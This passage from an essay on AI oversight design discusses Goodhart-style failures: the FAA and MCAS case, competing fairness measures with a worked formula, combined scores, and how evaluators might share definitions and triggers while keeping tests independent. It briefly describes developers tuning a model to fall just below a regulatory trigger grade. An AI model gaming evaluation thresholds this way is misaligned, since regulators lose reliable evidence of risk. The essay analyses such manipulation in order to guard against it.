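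The failure happened at least partly because key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. An agency that cared only about safety could have missed the danger for the same reason. The case therefore supports the claim that schedule pressure reached people who made decisions for the regulator, but it does not show that a change in the regulator's formal measures caused the crashes.

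AI institutes could drift in a similar way without delegating anything to developers. If an institute judges itself by the share of models it tests before launch, each launch date becomes a deadline for the institute. It could score 100% by spending only four days on each model. Reporting how often its staff had enough time to finish their planned tests would reveal that choice.

### Measures that limit each other

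Gasser and co-authors argue in Issues in Science and Technology for several measures that constrain one another, each covering one aspect of a system. In automated hiring, one measure might cover how accurately the software picks suitable candidates, another whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and a third whether it works equally well on different sets of applicants. Using them together reveals when software improves on one measure by doing worse on another. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, so that a company cannot satisfy all of them in the same way.

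A combined score removes this protection. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, for an average of 40. The company could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people better and still score 40. Most people would find that trade-off unacceptable. Similarly, an AI developer with a combined score could offset weaker safeguards with better programming.

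The same article opposes standardising sustainability ratings, although its authors had documented how much the ratings disagree. They warn that a standard rating would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would remove the incentive to find a better one. They would instead standardise what companies disclose and make raters publish their methods and use the same categories. The remaining differences would be "divergence in opinion, not disagreement about facts".

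That may be too optimistic, since the raters disagreed even about matters of public record. With common disclosure, an investor could at least see which rater was wrong.

Some measures cannot agree even when everyone has the same facts. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, discuss three measures of fairness that are linked by a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose Larkfield uses software to flag customers who misuse its model. p is the share of all customers who misuse the model, and PPV is the share of flagged customers who do. FNR is the share of misusers the software fails to flag, and FPR is the share of other customers it flags.

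Suppose PPV is 80% and FNR is 20% for two groups of customers. If 20% of the first group are guilty, the software flags 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% of its innocent customers. If 5% of the second group are guilty, it flags only about 1%. Larkfield can truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, even though an innocent customer in the first group is nearly five times as likely to get one. Larkfield cannot equalise PPV, FNR and the false positive rate across these two groups unless the software is perfect.

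Dai and Xiao would keep all three, because each reflects a view of fairness that some people hold. They cite research on 18 datasets in which many models came close to satisfying conflicting measures once the researchers allowed small differences between groups. They also argue that training a model on conflicting measures makes it harder for the model to exploit any one of them. Evaluators should be careful with this last argument, because if developers train on every available measure, none is left to serve as an independent test.

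A drawback of having many measures is that a company can advertise whichever one makes it look best. Somebody still has to decide which measures should have a required minimum and which can be traded off against each other.

### A possible division of labour

These cases suggest that AI overseers should share definitions, evidence formats and the triggers for a response, but keep test content, funding and conclusions independent. This is an inference, since nobody has tested the whole arrangement on AI and the closest precedent, MDSAP, covers factories. Each part of the arrangement also has a drawback.

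| Part | Arrangement | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Shared | What counts as an attack outside the assignment | Everyone may overlook a harm that the definitions leave out |
| Evidence format | Shared | Model version, harness, token budget and number of runs | Staff time, and reports written to satisfy a checklist |
| Response triggers | Shared | The grade at which Larkfield must answer | Results that fall conveniently just below the trigger |
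| Test content | Independent | Each evaluator writes its own tasks | Duplicated work and scores that are harder to compare |
| Funding | Independent | No developer or single donor pays for every evaluator | More administration, and smaller teams |
| Conclusions | Independent | Each government decides whether the risk is acceptable | Contradictory demands on the developer |

Independent tests catch more dangers than a shared test but also produce more false alarms. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a real danger and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. If they share one test and make the same mistakes, the group has the same rates. If their tests are independent and any one of them can raise an alarm, the chance that all three miss a real danger falls to 2.7%, but the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14%. The extra false alarms are tolerable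 if an alarm only obliges Larkfield to answer, but they would be much more disruptive if every alarm stopped a release.

Shared triggers may be the hardest part to protect from manipulation. Gujarat's auditors reported suspiciously many pollution readings just below the legal limit, and an AI developer could likewise adjust a model until it barely avoids a grade 4. Regulators can make this less useful by acting on different combinations of grades, as South Korea does, and by reading the evidence behind a grade 3. Reading the evidence properly takes skilled staff, so a small regulator that joined the scheme to save money might save less than it hoped.

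OpenAI's playbook already asks evaluators to disclose much of the evidence a common format would need, and developers could adopt such a format without a new law. Voluntary triggers are less reliable, because a developer can withdraw from them when a finding becomes inconvenient. Few device manufacturers joined the single audit until Canada made it a condition of selling there.
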